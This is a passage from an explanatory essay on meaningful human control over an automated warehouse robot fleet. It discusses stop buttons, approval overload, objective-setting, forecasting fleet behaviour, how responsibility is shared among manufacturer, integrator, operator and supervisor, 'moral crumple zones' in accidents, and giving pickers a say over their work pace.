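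A site can also improve tracking by changing the floor layout instead of the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. A fence between robots and a footpath works the same way, by keeping the robots out of a situation they handle badly.

How much control people feel they have can differ from how much they actually have. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, combines measurements of behaviour with questionnaires about the driver's experience of control. A warehouse would need both too, since a supervisor can overestimate her control over the robots.

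### Four people who seem to be in control

A supervisor may be able to stop all 200 robots in a fleet without being able to see why they move. She can prevent a danger she recognises, but she can't tell a sensible detour from a fault, so she is likely to stop the fleet too often or too late. A manager or designer who understands the fleet could still have meaningful control over it without being at the console, but the supervisor's stop button isn't evidence that anyone has that control.

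A supervisor who must approve every change has little control if she doesn't have time to check them. If a request arrives every five seconds, she gets 720 an hour. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, she can examine at most a quarter of them and has to approve the rest unchecked. Managers could test her influence by planting bad changes among the good ones. If she approved 99% of the good changes and 96% of the bad ones, the fleet would behave almost exactly as it would without her, and her approvals would mostly just record that she had signed off.

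A manager who sets the fleet's objective and reviews the results, but approves nothing live, has less contact with the robots than either supervisor. Yet she is the most likely of the three to pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can control something at a distance in time and space. She passes if the fleet changes when she changes the objective, if she understands the objective's main effects, and if her reviews come soon enough. With monthly reviews, a picker could work at a harmful pace for four weeks before the manager noticed, so she needs limits that hold between reviews and somebody on site who can respond to an emergency.

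A stop button can also disrupt so much work that supervisors hesitate to use it. Suppose every full stop prevents the fleet from completing 3,600 jobs, and the supervisor thinks there is a 5% chance that something is seriously wrong. If she always stops the fleet at that level of suspicion, she will cause an average of 19 false alarms for every justified stop, and those false alarms will prevent 68,400 jobs. If her manager also questions her after each one, she will probably wait until she is certain. Longo (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on people who work with drone swarms, that operators may keep formal responsibility but lose the practical conditions they need to interrupt or disagree.

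If nobody stops the whole robot fleet for a year, it may be because no stop was needed or because operators were afraid to order one. Managers can find out by staging doubtful cases in exercises and watching what operators do. They can also make stopping less disruptive by letting operators stop a single zone, and promise not to penalise false alarms raised in good faith.

### The argument that control is already lost

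A sceptic could argue that no arrangement of supervisors and managers gives people control of such a fleet:

1. To control a system, people have to review its decisions.
2. If each of 200 robots makes a choice every two seconds, the fleet makes 100 decisions a second.
3. Nobody can review 100 decisions a second.
4. So nobody controls the fleet.

Most of these decisions are small, such as whether to drive on, wait or turn. But the robots make 2.88 million of them in an eight-hour shift, and if each took five seconds to review, the site would need 500 people reviewing at once. Whether human control is practical therefore depends on whether it requires people to review these decisions.

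Baum and colleagues describe a related problem with AI agents, software that plans and carries out many steps by itself. Reviewing every action takes away the independence that made the agent worth using, but a person who reviews only overall patterns afterwards may find the harm too late. In their example, an AI secretary declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week most of them fall on students who needed supervision, which the head would never have wanted.

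The example supports the sceptic, because small, reasonable decisions can add up to something that nobody chose. But it also weakens the first premise, because the head of the group could have approved every refusal and still missed the pattern. Similarly, a fleet that always sends the next shelf to the shortest queue can overload the fastest picker, even though someone who checked each delivery would find nothing wrong.

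The usual reply is that people can control objectives, limits and exceptions instead. Managers control other people's work this way, by saying what they want and what is off limits, then assessing the results. Baum and colleagues' version has four parts: the purposes of the work, the boundaries on what the software may do, the wider considerations it should respect, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to a person. People then repeatedly inspect what happened and revise these instructions. At the invented site, the manager would write the instructions, and the supervisor would handle the roughly 25 exceptions an hour.

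The comparison with employees has limits. An employee picks up unwritten expectations from training and colleagues, and a manager can ask whether she understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues point out that people can't rely on either with an AI agent, so they have to spell out their reasons in advance. Their account also covers only one person in charge of one or more AI systems, not agents that negotiate with one another or cases in which a whole organisation is in charge. It therefore applies only partly to a warehouse run by a company, and less well to a fleet whose robots bargain over jobs than to one with a central manager.

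### Can anyone foresee what an objective will do?

The sceptic can reasonably reply that setting an objective gives a person control only if she can foresee roughly what it will lead to, and that fleet behaviour may not be that predictable. Longo notes that the drones in a swarm follow fairly simple local rules but together behave in complex ways. In a warehouse, a small change in the weight given to distance could move a queue from one end of the building to the other. A manager who changes the weight without knowing this doesn't control the result, even though she caused it.

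The manager needs to forecast the outcomes that matter, such as the longest wait or the fastest picking pace, but not every robot's position. Similarly, a transport planner may have a good idea of how long the queue at a bridge will be without knowing where each car will be. Operating limits help even where the manager's forecasts fail, but she can set them only on harms that somebody has thought of.

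The dispute is therefore partly about facts, and a site could collect evidence on it:

- **Forecasts.** Before each change, the manager writes down a range for 20 measures and says that she is 90% sure of each. About 18 should come true. If the measures are independent and she really is that good, 14 or fewer will come true only about 1% of the time.
- **Steering.** Engineers give one goal more weight and see whether the fleet moves in the intended direction, and what else changes.
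- **Surprises.** Staff count the harmful events that no limit or alarm covered. If the count falls with each revision, people are learning to direct the fleet. If each correction produces a new kind of trouble, the sceptic has a strong case.
- **Delay.** Staff measure how long a harmful pattern lasts before somebody corrects it.

Good results would support the reply only for that site and planner, and a newly trained model would need new tests. The answer may well differ between a simple rule on a roomy floor and a trained model on a crowded one. Baum and colleagues conclude that if a system can't meet the requirements for control, an organisation should hold off using it instead of weakening the requirements.

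They also recognise that the written objectives, review meetings and revision logs they propose can create an appearance of control even if nothing changes as a result. An auditor could check for this by asking for three occasions when a review changed what the fleet did.

### Who answers for what

Four parties share control of most fleets. The manufacturer makes the robots or their software, and the integrator combines them with a particular building and its other systems. The site operator is the company that runs the warehouse, and the supervisor works for it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that responsibility should match ability and authority. Under that principle, a fair division of moral responsibility would look roughly like the one below, though the law may divide responsibility differently.

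| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The design, the defaults and what the software records | A planner that ignores its settings, or a known weakness that customers never heard about |
| Integrator | The map, the scanner settings and the links between systems | A protective field that is too short for the load |
| Site operator | The objective, the limits, staffing and targets | A harmful pace, or a supervisor with too many robots |
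| Supervisor | Her response to problems she can see and has time for | Ignoring a clear alarm, or reopening a zone without checking it |

In practice, the person blamed for an accident may have had little control over the technology involved. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

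Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Newspapers mainly blamed "human error".

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They mishandled a stall, and 228 people died a little over four minutes after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on this model, but not yet on this plane. Under US rules, the pilot in command remains directly responsible for an aircraft no matter how much of the flight the computer controls. Elish observes that the industry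 has distributed control without distributing responsibility to match.

When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested within days that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was off. The driver may also have been watching a video.

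In each of these accidents, the person nearest the machine made mistakes, or may have, and Elish argues that attention stopped there. She chose the cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often it happens. She also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed instead, after a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and by the time the press reported it, months of inquiry had already identified the cause.

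The supervisor at the invented site could be blamed for an accident that other people's decisions helped cause. If she reopens a zone while 20 other requests are waiting, and a robot hits a mechanic who was still inside, the log will contain her click and the time. It probably won't include the manager's decision a year earlier to add 40 robots without adding staff, or the vendor's choice to leave the mechanic's tag off the restart screen. An investigation that starts from the log will therefore identify her first. Longo recommends assigning responsibility to specific roles in advance, because blame otherwise tends to fall on the operator nearest the system.

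Baum and colleagues argue that when a user and a provider share responsibility for a harm, each can owe a full explanation for it. They also argue that a person in charge owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for a harm that she had no chance to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that kind.

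On this view, an injured mechanic could demand an explanation from the site operator without first proving that somebody was careless. But four parties who all owe an explanation might each wait for the others. The site operator could prevent this by naming one manager who has to answer first, and by buying only from suppliers who agree to hand over their records. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of who pays compensation.

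### What say should the pickers have?

The pickers don't supervise the fleet, but it sets their pace, and the injury findings suggest that pace may matter a good deal to their health. The fleet should therefore respond to their reasons too. Baum and colleagues argue that people affected by an AI system should be able to challenge what it does, and that this requires recognised standing and resources as well as readable records. For example, a record showing that a picker received 360 items an hour is of little use to her if nobody has to reply to her complaint.

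The case for giving pickers a say is practical as well as moral. A picker feels a sore shoulder weeks before it appears in an injury record. She may also be the first to notice that the fleet sends her more work whenever she speeds up. She could ask a human dispatcher to slow the flow of work, but when software sets her pace, she may not know whom to ask.

One objection to giving pickers a say in robot settings is that managers answer to customers and owners for the results, and need the authority to deliver them. Consultation also takes time, and pickers disagree among themselves. Some would accept a faster pace for higher pay, and a majority could vote for a pace that injures an older colleague. These are good reasons not to put every setting to a vote, but they are weaker reasons to deny pickers a say in the few settings that directly affect their bodies.

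The pickers' say could therefore depend on what a decision does to them:

| Decision | Pickers' say |
|---|---|
| Which aisle a robot takes | None, unless it affects their safety |
| A new planner or objective | Consultation before the trial, and access to the results |
| The cap on shelves per station | Joint agreement, within a health limit that neither side can raise |
| A short pause at a picker's own station | The picker decides |

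Only informing workers would fall well short of this. Where the EU's AI Act requires employers to tell workers about high-risk AI, it doesn't give those workers a vote on the objective.

The pauses would delay less work than managers might fear. If each of the 12 pickers held back the robots for two minutes an hour, 40 of the 1,200 shelves due each hour would arrive late, or about 3%. But the site would have to leave these pauses out of its performance figures, because a picker couldn't risk pressing the pause button if her pauses counted against her.
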